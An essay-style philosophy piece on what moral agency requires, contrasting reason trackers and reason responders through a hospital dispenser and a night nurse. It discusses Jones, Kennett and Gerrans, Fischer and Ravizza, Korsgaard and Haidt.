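# Reason trackers and reason responders: what moral agency requires, and whether it needs a self-model that extends over time

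## Moral agents, reasons, and the difference between tracking and responding

A moral agent is a being whose conduct can be morally right or wrong and whom others can hold to account for it. Most adults are moral agents, but newborn babies and thermostats are not. Philosophers disagree about which abilities moral agency requires, and much of the disagreement concerns reasons. In 2003 the philosopher Karen Jones called an agent a "reason tracker" if it does what reasons favour without needing any idea of a reason, and a "reason responder" if it acts on reasons because it takes them to be reasons. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Philip Gerrans and the psychologist Cordelia Fine then argued for two claims that critics dispute: that only reason responders are moral agents, and that a reason responder must conceive of itself as lasting through time.

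### Moral agents and moral patients

Some definitions of "moral agent" require more than the one above. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel* (Fileva and Tresan 2019) quotes Russ Shafer-Landau's ethics textbook, which defines a moral agent as someone who can guide behaviour by moral reasoning and who is therefore fit for praise or blame. That may turn out to be true of every moral agent. But using it as a definition rules out in advance any being that never reasons about morality, and whether such a being can be a moral agent is a large part of the dispute. The definition above leaves that question open. On either definition, a moral agent need not be good, and we can blame a swindler because he is a moral agent.

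A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Babies are moral patients but not moral agents. On most views, the same is true of dogs, because a person who kicks a dog for fun wrongs it, but a dog that bites someone has done nothing wrong, even if there is good reason to muzzle it.

Moral agents that are not moral patients are harder to find, but we can describe one. It would understand what it owes to others, keep or break its obligations, and be able to explain and answer for what it did, but nothing would ever go well or badly for it. A Kantian would object that rational agency itself gives a being a claim to respect, so every moral agent is also a moral patient, but this relies on a substantive moral theory and does not follow from what the two terms mean. Because the terms differ in meaning, evidence that an animal suffers bears on whether we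 can wrong it but leaves open whether it can wrong us.

### Acting in accordance with a reason and acting for it

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. Most philosophers take such considerations to be facts, so a person can have a normative reason without knowing it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acted on. The two often coincide, but Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, uses a familiar kind of case where they differ. Bernard asks for a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks and smells right. The fact that it is petrol counts heavily against drinking it, but plays no part in Bernard's thinking because he believes the glass holds gin.

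To extend the story, suppose the telephone rings and Bernard walks off, leaving the glass untouched. He has done what the balance of reasons favoured. He has acted in accordance with the reason not to drink, but not for that reason, because the petrol had nothing to do with why he left.

Safaei thinks that acting for a normative reason requires more than the normative reason and the motivating reason being the same consideration. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for trade. In Safaei's version, he protects that reputation so carefully that he looks out for the very features that make a price fair. The fairness of the price both justifies and motivates what he does, yet he hardly seems to be responding to the demands of fairness.

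Replying that the shopkeeper cares about fairness only as a means does not help with a case that Safaei takes from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. Jean's friend has missed the bus on the morning of an important meeting, and Jean drives her to the meeting because she wants, for its own sake, to spare her the embarrassment. This is a good reason, and that morning it is decisive. But perhaps Jean would have driven her friend whatever else was at stake, even if that meant leaving a small child alone in the house. If so, it was partly luck that the reason she acted on also settled what she should do.

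Jean may lack sensitivity to how much the reason weighs. Safaei takes up Errol Lord's proposal that an agent responds to a fact as a reason only if the fact's being a reason helps to explain why the agent acted. Safaei argues that this doesn't require the agent to believe that she has a reason. He points out that most children, and presumably some adults, can respond to reasons and earn credit for doing the right thing without having the concept of a normative reason. People who have the concept usually act well without stopping to apply it. Safaei therefore requires a competence instead of a belief, a kind of know-how in using considerations of the relevant sort. If he is right, there are many cases between according with reasons by luck and thinking explicitly about them, and a simple division of agents into two kinds will have trouble accommodating them all.

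### Jones's two kinds of agent

Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, develops her distinction by considering the emotions. She observes that people sometimes detect a real and important reason through an emotion, though they cannot put the reason into words and may even have judged, on reflection, that no such reason exists. She asks what this means for the traditional view that weakness of will, acting against one's own better judgement, is always irrational, since a person who follows such an emotion may be doing what she has most reason to do. But detecting a reason is different from governing oneself by reasons. Jones calls an agent that can do the first a reason tracker and an agent that can do the second a reason responder.

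A reason tracker registers reasons and behaves in accordance with them, without needing the concept of a reason. A reason responder acts on reasons because it takes them to be reasons, and it can question and correct how it does this. *Emotions, Reflection and Moral Agency* (Mackenzie 2010) describes a reason responder as someone who guides her actions by considerations she thinks justify them, and who can tell a reason from a mere desire, an automatic emotional reaction or a rationalisation. Mackenzie's example is a driver who is enraged by another motorist and has a strong urge to shout abuse. A reason responder can assess the urge by asking whether it gives her any good reason to shout. For Jones, a reason responder also has a standing commitment to "habits of reflective self-monitoring".

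The two terms classify agents by their capacities rather than classifying individual actions. A reason responder spends much of the day tracking. For example, she brakes for a child in the road before she has thought about the child. She is still a responder at that moment because she has the relevant capacity all along and uses it when something calls for it.

Jones's sense of "respond" is easily confused with two others. Safaei's children respond to reasons in his sense, but they would not be reason responders in Jones's sense because they lack the concept of a reason. In John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, "reasons-responsiveness" means that the mechanism producing an action would recognise reasons and act on them across a range of circumstances. One cannot simply assume that an agent with such a mechanism takes anything to be a reason.

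### The dispenser and the nurse

An invented example shows both kinds of agent. A hospital patient is allergic to penicillin, and a doctor has prescribed amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. At ten in the evening, the ward's automatic dispenser compares the order with the allergies in the patient's record, finds a match and keeps the drawer locked. At two in the morning, someone carries another dose of the drug up from the pharmacy. The night nurse reads the label, looks at the patient's wristband and puts the dose aside. Earlier that evening, she had promised the patient's family that she would call them in the morning.

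The dispenser and the nurse both withheld the drug, and the fact that it could kill the patient was a normative reason to withhold it. The dispenser's behaviour accords with that reason, and not through the kind of luck that saved Bernard, since engineers made the lock depend on the allergy entry to guard against this danger. So the dispenser is a very simple reason tracker, or something close to one. A sceptic could say that it registers a line in a database, and that the only reasons in the story belong to the engineers and the nurse.

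The nurse withholds the drug because it would harm the patient, and she takes that to be a reason to withhold it. The difference between her and the dispenser shows when the record is wrong. Suppose the entry dates from a childhood rash that a later test traced to a virus. The dispenser's drawer stays locked, but the nurse can question the entry, call the doctor, and conclude that what she took for a reason was not one. Or suppose the allergy is real but mild, and nothing else will treat the infection. She can then see the allergy as a reason to withhold the drug but judge that the need for treatment outweighs it. Engineers could write a rule for each of these situations, and another for the next one, and the dispenser would then track more reasons and track them better. It is much less obvious that any number of such rules would make it take something as a reason.

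If the dispenser had released the drug, the hospital would have looked for the fault among the people who built, configured and maintained it, but if the nurse had given the drug, she would have had to answer for it herself. So we already treat her as a moral agent and the machine as equipment. We can't learn from this practice which of the many differences between them justifies it, since she also feels fear and pity, belongs to a profession, and can lose her job.

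### From rationality to morality, and from the moment to a life

Jones drew her distinction in work on rationality, and Kennett and Fine (2009) made it a test of moral agency. Their paper, *Will the real moral judgment please stand up?*, replied to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose social intuitionist model attributes moral judgement mainly to fast, automatic, emotionally charged intuitions. They saw the model as a challenge to the idea that people can grasp and respond to reasons at all, and answered that nobody makes a real moral judgement without a capacity to shape and endorse such judgements on reflection. On their view, moral agents have to be reason responders. In *Neurosentimentalism and moral agency*, Gerrans and Kennett (2010) objected to theories that consider only what happens in the mind at the moment of judgement. They argued that agency depends on memory and imagination,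 which let a person give herself reasons that outlast the impulse of the moment. Zarpentine (2016), in *Moral Judgement, Agency and Affect*, disputed their reading of the evidence from brain damage. Fileva and Tresan denied both that moral agency requires the kind of imagination Gerrans and Kennett have in mind and that only moral agents can make moral judgements.

This later stage of the debate bears on the example because of the nurse's promise to the family. Everything that matters is in front of her when she puts the dose aside, but her reason for calling at seven is a promise she made the evening before. A timer could also place the call and, in a loose sense, track that reason. For the nurse to call because she promised, it seems she must in some way take the promise to be hers. Philosophers and psychologists have a few terms for the ways she might do this.

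*Synchronic* means concerning a single time, and *diachronic* means concerning an agent across time. Gerrans and Kennett (2019), in *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, imagine a judge who has lost her memory of past events but kept her legal knowledge and her ability to reason. Her synchronic abilities are intact, so she decides each case correctly when she hears it. If the same case came back, she would decide it the same way without remembering that she had heard it before.

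*Episodic memory* is memory of events as one lived through them. *Semantic memory* is memory of facts, including facts about oneself. The nurse has an episodic memory if she recalls standing in the corridor with the patient's daughter and promising to ring. If she has forgotten the conversation but still knows that she made the promise, her remaining memory is semantic.

In *Mental time travel, dynamic evaluation, and moral agency*, Gerrans and Kennett (2017) describe *mental time travel* as "the ability to simulate alternative pasts and futures". Fileva and Tresan add three conditions. It must be something a person does, which excludes a trauma victim's involuntary flashbacks. It must be experiential, like remembering or imagining the taste of the pesto before ordering it, rather than merely knowing that one ate it last week. And the person must figure in the scene, so picturing a patch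 of blue is not enough unless one also pictures oneself looking at the blue wall. In a moral example from a short summary of their paper, Sally asks whether her mother was wrong to keep her from her father after the divorce, and tries to recall what it was like to be his daughter.

*Autonoetic awareness*, or autonoesis, is the sense that an experience one remembers or imagines is one's own. It can apparently fail while the memory survives. Gerrans and Kennett cite a patient, R.B., who could still picture himself studying with friends in his residence hall but felt as though someone else had described the scene to him.

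A *diachronic self-model* is an agent's representation of itself as the same agent in the past, present and future. Such models range from a life that a person can relive in memory and try out in imagination to a list of true facts about what she has done and means to do. Gerrans and Kennett illustrate the difference with their judge, who wakes up one morning in Malaysia and asks where her family is. Someone explains that she decided to divorce, give her money to her children and move abroad. She understands the explanation, but the decision does not feel like hers. They think that an agent with only this outside knowledge of herself has compromised agency. Fileva and Tresan grant that acting on principle seems to require some awareness of one's past actions and future options, but they see no need for that awareness to be experiential.

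Two questions remain. The first is whether tracking moral reasons is enough for moral agency. The dispenser tracks them in a small way, and a far better tracker might do so in every part of life. If tracking is not enough, the second question is whether responding to reasons requires a self-model that extends over time, or whether a nurse with no sense of yesterday or tomorrow could still put the dose aside for the right reason and be answerable for having done it.

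## How an agent can track reasons without the concept of a reason

Whether tracking reasons could be enough for moral agency depends partly on how much an agent can do by tracking alone. The hospital's automatic dispenser is a good first example because an engineer could open it and identify every part.

### The parts of tracking

To track a reason, an agent needs a state that registers some reason-giving feature of its situation, a link from that state to its behaviour, and a history that explains why the link exists. In the dispenser, the feature is the patient's allergy, the state is the match between order and record, the link is the circuit that locks the drawer, and the history is the engineers' decision to install that circuit.

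The history distinguishes tracking from coincidence, even though it changes nothing about what the drawer does tonight. Suppose a wiring fault jams another drawer whenever the patient's bed number is odd, and this week all the allergic patients happen to be in odd-numbered beds. That drawer also has an internal state linked to its behaviour, and it stays shut for the right patients. But it doesn't track allergies, because they have nothing to do with why odd numbers jam it. The match will disappear when the patients change beds next week.

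Such a history can come from natural selection or training as well as from design. Animals that gagged at the smell of rotting meat poisoned themselves less often and left more offspring, so their descendants gag at it too, though they know nothing about bacteria. Training can do something similar within a single life. A guide dog stops at the edge of a railway platform even when its owner tells it to go on, because trainers rewarded it for stopping at drops.

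None of this requires the concept of a reason. The dog has to notice the drop and stop, but it doesn't have to think that the drop counts against going forward. Its behaviour fits the reasons so well largely because of what its trainers did.

### Emotions as trackers

Jones's *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency* starts from the idea that an emotion can alert someone to a reason she can't articulate. The same parts explain how this could work. Suppose the night nurse passes a sleeping patient, feels uneasy and turns back. His chart is normal and she can't say why she is uneasy. But his breathing has become slightly faster and he has stopped shifting in his sleep, and several of her earlier patients did the same a few hours before they collapsed.

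Her unease registers the danger. It keeps her attention on the patient and makes her want to call the doctor, and it does so because of those earlier nights and whatever evolution contributed to human fear. People can learn to respond to a pattern of cues with a feeling without learning to describe the pattern, so she can detect the danger and still be unable to explain it to the doctor. She might even read the chart again, conclude that there is no reason to call, and call anyway because the feeling won't go away. She would then be doing what she has most reason to do, even though she thinks she is being silly. The best-known literary example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong.

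An emotion can feel the same whether or not it is tracking anything important. In *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) describes how a perceived slight can ruin an evening even if we know that nobody meant any harm, and how we later find that we can't account for our behaviour. Presumably the anger responds to something that often accompanies an insult, such as a tone of voice, but is present this time without one. The strength of a feeling is therefore poor evidence that it is tracking a reason. To judge whether her unease is tracking one, the nurse would need to know how often it had been right before.

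An agent can also track reasons through habit. Williams (2017), in *Responsibility, Rationality and Judgment*, points out that people can act honestly without thinking about honesty or about reasons to be honest. Schrynemakers (2022), in *Animal Morality*, argues that animals can act on moral emotions such as concern, and even select unconsciously among their motives, without being aware of their reasons as reasons.

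### Fischer and Ravizza's test

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza give a detailed test for sensitivity to reasons. They designed it for people, as part of a theory of moral responsibility, but parts of it apply to any tracker. Fischer explains in *Precis of My Way* (2010) that we hold fixed the kind of mechanism that produced an action, vary the reasons, and see whether the agent would respond suitably. By "mechanism" he means roughly the way the action came about, such as ordinary practical reasoning.

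*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes two standards that Fischer and Ravizza rejected. The first requires an agent to recognise and act on every sufficient reason, so a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong would not be responsible for stealing. The second requires the agent to do so in only one possible case, which is too low a standard. A thief would meet it even if he could resist stealing only when a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading *Ham on Rye*. Fischer and Ravizza settled on a middle standard, *moderate reasons-responsiveness*, which is strict about recognising reasons and lenient about acting on them.

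*Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) divides Fischer and Ravizza's condition for receptivity into two clauses. First, there must be possible scenarios in which the same kind of mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the agent recognises that reason. Second, these scenarios must form an understandable pattern. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for $50, and you would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. That pattern is not understandable, so you would fail the second clause.

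To find the pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. The agent's answers must make sense to someone who understands her values and beliefs. The pattern must also be "minimally grounded in reality", which presumably rules out a consistent delusion.

*Reactivity* is the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions. It requires only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. Fischer and Ravizza defend this weak requirement by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other.

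The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years and makes him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave the house if it caught fire, so he meets the condition. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home but are not inclined to blame him. They think he still differs from someone whose urges are truly irresistible.

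Even if Fred can flee a fire, it doesn't follow that he can also go to a wedding. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) likewise argues that reactivity divides into at least two sub-systems. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) treat reactivity as a matter of degree, which depends on how different things would have to be before the agent reacted. This suits trackers better than a single threshold. Fred's reactivity is low because it would take something as drastic as a burning house to get him outside.

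Fischer and Ravizza also require that some of the reasons the agent recognises be moral reasons, and Fischer adds that the agent must be able to recognise them as moral. A thief might see the risk of prison as a reason not to steal but see nothing else wrong with stealing. He could have an understandable pattern of recognition and still fail this requirement. According to *Are Psychopaths Responsible?*, the main worry about psychopaths in philosophy and law has been whether they genuinely grasp moral reasons. The moral requirement applies only to receptivity, so the one reason the agent would act on need not be moral.

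An agent can pass parts of this test and still be only a tracker, because "recognise" is ambiguous. Todd and Tognazzini describe receptivity as the ability to recognise that certain facts count for or against an action, which seems to require some grasp of what a reason is. In a thinner sense, a system recognises a reason if it registers the relevant feature and distinguishes it from others. An agent can show an orderly pattern of recognition in this thin sense, and react at least once, if it has a state that registers the feature, a link from that state to behaviour and a suitable history.

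Someone who recognises reasons in the fuller sense might still not be a reason responder as Jones uses the term. A responder can question and correct how she deals with reasons, whereas Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns how a mechanism would perform in different situations, whether or not the agent could improve it. Williams objects that "responding" is too passive a word for what responsible people do, which is to take considerations to be reasons. He also thinks that calling reasoning a mechanism presents something we do as something that happens in us. Fischer and Ravizza don't think passing the test is enough for responsibility. Secret electronic stimulation of someone's brain could make her respond well to reasons, so they also require that the mechanism be the agent's own.

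### Scoring the dispenser

To help distinguish a good pattern of behaviour from a grasp of reasons, suppose we give the dispenser twenty varied orders for penicillin and check each time whether it does what the balance of reasons favours.

| Invented case | Number | Reasons favour | Dispenser | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real allergy, correctly recorded | 6 | Withholding | Locks | 6 |
| No allergy, none recorded | 5 | Releasing | Opens | 5 |
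| Real allergy, but the entry is there only because a clerk copied it from another patient's record | 1 | Withholding | Locks | 1 |
| No allergy, but a false entry | 2 | Releasing | Locks | 0 |
| Real allergy that nobody recorded | 2 | Withholding | Opens | 0 |
| Mild recorded allergy, and nothing else will treat a deadly infection | 2 | Releasing | Locks | 0 |
| No allergy, but the patient has refused the drug | 2 | Withholding | Opens | 0 |

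The dispenser gets 12 of the 20 cases right. That figure depends on how many awkward cases we include, and on a ward with good records the machine might almost never go wrong. Its pattern of behaviour is more informative. Whether the drawer locks depends only on whether the record contains a matching entry. It locks in the eleven cases with a match and opens in the nine without one.

The dispenser reacts perfectly to what it registers, which we can't expect of a nurse. Its receptivity, in the thin sense, is also perfectly regular, but it is receptive only to entries in the record. Four of its eight errors occur because the record is wrong or incomplete. The other four occur because it has no state that registers how dangerous the infection is or whether the patient has refused treatment.

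A patient's refusal is a clear example of a moral reason, and the dispenser misses it both times. Preventing harm is also a moral reason, which the machine arguably registers through the allergy entries. But the lock would work the same way if the entries marked drugs the hospital wanted to save money on, so nothing in the dispenser's behaviour suggests that it recognises harm as a moral matter.

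Now suppose engineers add a field for refusals, let doctors mark emergencies that override the lock, and connect the record to the allergy clinic so that negative tests delete false entries. The dispenser then gets 18 of 20, missing only the unrecorded allergies. A nurse might get 17, because she can't know about those two allergies either and, late at night, trusts one of the false entries. The dispenser is now the better tracker on these cases, but we can't tell from the scores whether either of them takes the allergy to be a reason. We think the nurse does, based on other evidence, such as her ability to explain why she withheld a dose and to ask whether an entry is true. Similarly, we can't tell from a language model's score on a list of moral cases whether it takes anything in them to be a reason.

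### A pattern across cases or the right explanation

The case of the copied entry shows another limit of scoring. The patient is allergic and the drawer locks, so the dispenser gets a point, but the clerk's mistake matched the facts only by luck. It seems wrong to call the locking a response to her allergy.

Philosophers agree that a response to a reason must be more than a fluke, but they can explain this differently. Heering calls the dominant view *modalism*. It holds that the reason and the action must go together across a suitable range of possible cases, and Fischer and Ravizza's test fits this view. Heering defends *explanationism*, which holds that the connection depends on how the reason explains the actual action. On this account, two facts are connected non-accidentally if we can give a single explanation of why both hold that doesn't break down into separate explanations of each.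 An action is a response to a reason if the reason provides a rational explanation of it that is unified in this way.

In the case of the copied entry, the reason and the lock have separate explanations. The patient's immune system explains why there is a reason to withhold the drug, and the clerk's mistake explains why the drawer locks. In the six ordinary cases, the patient's allergy caused a reaction, a doctor recorded the reaction, and the entry locked the drawer. The allergy is therefore the reason to lock the drawer and also helps to explain why it locks. This may not yet be a *rational* explanation, so the dispenser may not respond to reasons in Heering's full sense, but the connection between the reason and the lock is not an accident.

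Modalists can reach the same verdict on the copied entry by considering the right possible cases. If the clerk had made the same mistake and the patient had not been allergic, the drawer would still have locked. But if we hold fixed only the general kind of mechanism, the dispenser follows its usual pattern across the cases, and the lucky lock looks like any other success. A modalist therefore needs a principle for choosing the cases, and the obvious one is to look at what explains the action.

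Todd and Tognazzini find a similar gap in a case about a person. Tony slaps you to amuse his friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise yours as one. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see, yet his mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons and sometimes reacts to them. Fischer and Ravizza could say that his odd pattern isn't understandable, but then they would also have to excuse him for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason.

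They could instead insist that anyone who can recognise some reasons of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. But then we can imagine a Tony who recognises no pain-based reasons but is sensitive to every other type. Todd and Tognazzini therefore consider also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the actual reason, which would handle Tony's case by tying the test more closely to the situation in which he acted.

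Explanationism also allows for responses that are not robust. Suppose the nurse notices the word "penicillin" on a badly printed label only because the light happens to catch it. If she had been standing slightly further to the left, she would have given the dose. But she puts the dose aside because of what she has read, and it would be strange to deny that she responded to the danger. A modalist could say that the relevant possibilities are those in which she can read the label, but selecting those possibilities again relies on knowing what explains her action.

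Like Heering, Fischer thinks that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events. He uses other possible cases only to describe what that sequence was like. We often find out what explains a behaviour by changing the circumstances and watching what happens. So a pattern across cases is good evidence of what a mechanism is sensitive to, but a particular act can still fit the pattern by luck.

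### Where tracking breaks down

Most trackers register a reason through a proxy, something that usually goes with it. The dispenser registers an entry, the gagging animal a smell, and the guide dog a drop. A proxy can be present without the reason or absent when the reason is there, since some good cheeses smell rotten and some deadly toxins have no smell. The nurse also relies on proxies, because she reads a label and a wristband rather than seeing the allergy itself, but she can question what she reads.

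A well-chosen proxy can still fail in unfamiliar cases. If a company starts selling a penicillin under a new name that isn't on the dispenser's list, the drawer will open for allergic patients, even though every part of the machine is working as the engineers intended.

A test that describes each case in full may miss a similar weakness in people. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* draws on autism research to argue that some people might pass Fischer and Ravizza's test without being responsible for a range of their actions. The paper discusses a study by Peterson and Bowler in which autistic participants did as well as others when asked what would have happened if a stated event had not occurred. Among those who answered correctly, only 44% also passed a standard test of understanding another person's false belief, compared with 76% of the comparison group. Peterson and Bowler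 suggested that the false-belief test was harder because participants had to think of the alternative situation themselves.

These tasks are very different from moral deliberation, and the results don't show that autistic people fail to recognise moral reasons. The paper cites evidence that they distinguish moral rules from conventions at least as well as other people do. But the difference between prompted and unprompted thinking matters for any agent. In Fischer and Ravizza's imaginary interview, the interviewer supplies the cases, so someone could answer well but miss the same reasons when nobody pointed them out.

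Tracking can also fail when reasons conflict, because an agent may register a reason without registering its weight. Jean had this problem, and so does the original dispenser in the two emergencies. Engineers could give the machine numerical weights, so that the drawer opens whenever the estimated risk from the infection exceeds that from the drug. An animal that stays near a predator longer when it is hungrier might be doing something comparable.

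Weights improve tracking, but they come from the same kind of history as the links and can fail in combinations that this history did not cover. If a dying patient refused the drug while delirious, for example, the right decision depends on whether her refusal still has its usual force. Engineers could add a device that adjusts the weights after bad outcomes, as many learning systems do, but the device would have to measure bad outcomes using another proxy.

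## What it takes to respond to reasons as reasons

A device that adjusts its own weights after bad outcomes does a little of what a reason responder does but, unlike a nurse, it can't judge whether its measure of a bad outcome is a good one. Responding to reasons takes several abilities, and we need to separate them before asking whether people have them.

### Four abilities

If the nurse's unease about a sleeping patient simply drives her to the telephone, she is only tracking. A responder can also treat the patient's fast breathing as counting in favour of a call. Being moved by the breathing isn't enough for this, just as pepper can make her sneeze without being her reason for sneezing. She treats the breathing as a reason when she sees it as bearing on what she should do, so that she could mention it to the doctor and expect him to give it some weight too.

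She can then ask whether it really counts. Perhaps the patient is only dreaming, and his breathing is no reason to call at all. Or perhaps it is a reason, but the only doctor on duty is resuscitating someone else.

She can also ask whether her own reactions are reliable. Everything looks alarming to her at the end of a double shift, and she may have noticed that she worries less about patients who are rude. If so, she can correct for it by asking a colleague to look, or by counting every patient's breaths on the hour whether she feels uneasy or not.

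Someone can have one of these abilities without another. Fred, the agoraphobic father who missed his daughter's wedding, may know that his fear exaggerates the danger and still be unable to leave the house. Jones therefore requires that a reason responder be able to reflect critically, be disposed to do so when needed, and be disposed to let the results control her behaviour. Fred would lack the last of these, at least when it comes to going outdoors. Jones also thinks that a responder must be able to reflect on her reasoning as well as on her perceptions, emotions and desires, since reasoning can go wrong too.

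Some machines check themselves in a limited way. A heart monitor can detect a fault in its own readings, such as a loose electrode, and sound an alarm. But engineers decided what counts as a fault, and the monitor can't question their decision the way a nurse can question the standards she learned in training. This may be partly a difference of degree, because the nurse also has to stop questioning somewhere.

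### Korsgaard on stepping back

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that people need to ask such questions because they are self-conscious, meaning they can attend to their own perceptions and desires as well as to the world. Suppose the nurse wants to sit down for ten minutes before her next round. Noticing the desire gives her what Korsgaard calls *reflective distance* from it. The desire's strength no longer settles what she will do, and she has to decide whether it gives her a reason to sit down. An agent without this distance would act on its impulses and never face that question.

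To answer the question, the nurse considers whether she can endorse acting on the desire. Korsgaard thinks people do this using their *practical identities*, descriptions under which they value themselves, such as nurse or mother. If skipping the round would be incompatible with being the nurse she takes herself to be, she cannot endorse acting on the desire. She can also question that identity. Korsgaard argues that this questioning ends with our identity as human beings, who need reasons to act, and that valuing this identity commits us to morality.

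The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied, in the same book, with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When he is tempted to spare someone, he reflects on who he is and steels himself to do what the code demands. He seems to have stepped back and endorsed his action just as Korsgaard describes. The example is a serious problem for her attempt to derive morality from reflection, but less of one for the claim that moral agency requires reflection. A moral agent need not be good, and a man who kills after thinking it over is a clear candidate for blame.

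A different worry is that reflection may be a poor model of how we control our own minds. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi describes the tempting thought that we control a thing by reflecting on it, deciding how it should be and then making it that way. People do control gardens this way. But when the nurse learns that an allergy entry is false, she looks at the test result and stops believing that the patient is allergic. She doesn't examine her belief, decide she would be better off without it and remove it. Responders do much of their correcting as she does, by thinking about the patient, and they turn to their own states of mind only when they have some cause to distrust them.

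### When the feeling is right and the judgement is wrong

On the traditional view, if the nurse calls the doctor because she feels uneasy, despite what she concluded from the chart, she has lost control of herself, even if the patient turns out to be dying. In *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, Jones challenges this verdict but still holds that reason responders govern themselves by reasons.

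Jones's argument relies on what the nurse would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the nurse would have stopped relying on her unease if she had had good grounds to think it was misleading her. Then she is overseeing the feeling even when she does nothing about it. Jones calls such guidance "virtual". Similarly, a driving instructor with a second set of pedals supervises the whole lesson, even if he never touches the brake.

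The nurse can also monitor her judgement. Perhaps she trusts the chart too much because a consultant once mocked her for calling him in when nothing was wrong. If she had been monitoring herself properly, she would have distrusted her conclusion. Jones argues that in such a case, acting on the emotion can express the agent's commitment to being guided by reasons more fully than acting on the judgement would.

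Jones relies on the nurse's self-monitoring to explain why her unease is under rational guidance, but she also has to say that this monitoring failed to catch the bad judgement. This seems to require the same capacity to be both working and not working. The best reply is probably that people monitor some of their responses better than others. Years of feedback may have taught the nurse when to trust her unease, while nobody has ever made her examine her deference to charts. If so, how far someone is a responder varies from one kind of response to another, more than the simple division into two kinds of agent implies.

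Hinchman (2012), in *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia*, accepts much of Jones's insight but denies that acting against one's own judgement is ever rational. ("Akrasia" is the Greek word for weakness of will.) His argument depends on two ways of reading the rule that we should intend to do what we judge we ought to do:

- *Narrow*: if you judge that you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
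- *Wide*: rationality requires that, if you judge that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

On the narrow reading of the rule, judging that you ought to do something requires you to intend to do it. On the wide reading, you can also satisfy the rule by giving up the judgement. The philosopher John Broome supports the wide reading because the narrow one seems to let you create obligations just by making judgements. If you ought to do what rationality requires, merely judging that you ought to pursue a foolish end would make it true that you ought to pursue it.

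Hinchman uses the wide possibility to describe what someone like the nurse can do. While she judges that she shouldn't call but intends to, her attitudes conflict and she isn't being rational. But she can treat her reluctance to act on the judgement as grounds for mistrusting it, and so abandon the judgement. This counts as reasoning if the mistrust is reasonable, but not if she forgets what she had concluded or rebels against it out of perversity.

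So Jones and Hinchman would judge the moment of the telephone call differently, but both think the nurse's rationality lies in her readiness to mistrust the right things. The contrast between feeling and judgement may be less sharp than the example suggests. In *Response to Nancy Daukas*, Jones (2012) recalls that she once took belief to be the easy side of the contrast, but felt she understood it less the more she thought about emotions.

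### Haidt's challenge

All this assumes that reflection can affect what people judge and do. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argued that in moral matters it rarely does so directly. According to his social intuitionist model, someone who sees or hears about an action has a moral intuition, which comes with a feeling that the action is good or bad. The person isn't aware of having weighed any evidence. The intuition leads straight to a judgement. Reasoning comes afterwards, if at all, usually because somebody has asked for an explanation.

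Haidt compares this reasoning to that of a lawyer defending a client, rather than a judge seeking the truth. In his best-known example, a brother and sister decide to have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and are glad they did. Many people say at once that this was wrong and mention the risk of inbreeding or emotional harm. When someone reminds them that the story rules these out, they tend to keep the judgement and look for another reason.

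The model does include some reasoning that changes minds. One person's arguments can trigger new intuitions in another, whose arguments may then affect the first. Haidt also allows that an individual can privately overrule a weak intuition by logic, or think about a situation until a competing intuition appears. But he thinks both are rare except in settings such as formal interviews and among people such as philosophers.

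If he is right, the nurse may have withheld the penicillin because of an automatic reaction and made up her explanation afterward. Human beings would then perhaps be good trackers of moral reasons who also explain what they do, and the nurse would differ much less from the dispenser than she seemed to.

*Educated Intuitions* (Sauer 2014) illustrates the challenge with a story about table manners. In eleventh-century Venice, people were outraged when a Greek princess ate with a fork, and they saw her early death as divine punishment. Europeans later came to find it disgusting to eat from a shared bowl or spit under the table. We now defend these changes as hygienic, but the feelings changed long before anybody knew about germs.

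### Can people control their automatic judgements?

Before her joint reply to Haidt with Kennett, Fine (2006) reviewed the psychological evidence in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?* Much of that evidence concerns stereotypes, because Haidt had used an experiment on stereotyping to support the direct link from intuition to judgement. In that experiment, Patricia Devine flashed words at participants too briefly for them to notice. The share of words related to a negative stereotype of Black people was 80% for one group and 20% for the other, and the rest were neutral. Participants then read about a man called Donald, who, for example, refused to pay his rent until his flat was repainted. The group shown more stereotype-related words rated him as significantly more hostile.

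Fine accepts this result but cites others in which people broke the link. Thompson and colleagues first exposed participants to words for good or bad personality traits, then asked them to form an impression of someone. They encouraged some participants to be accurate, and kept some busy rehearsing digits. The words influenced everyone's impressions except those of participants who were encouraged to be accurate and had no digits to rehearse. Automatic processes don't need attention, so these participants must have used some slower, deliberate process before they reached a judgement.

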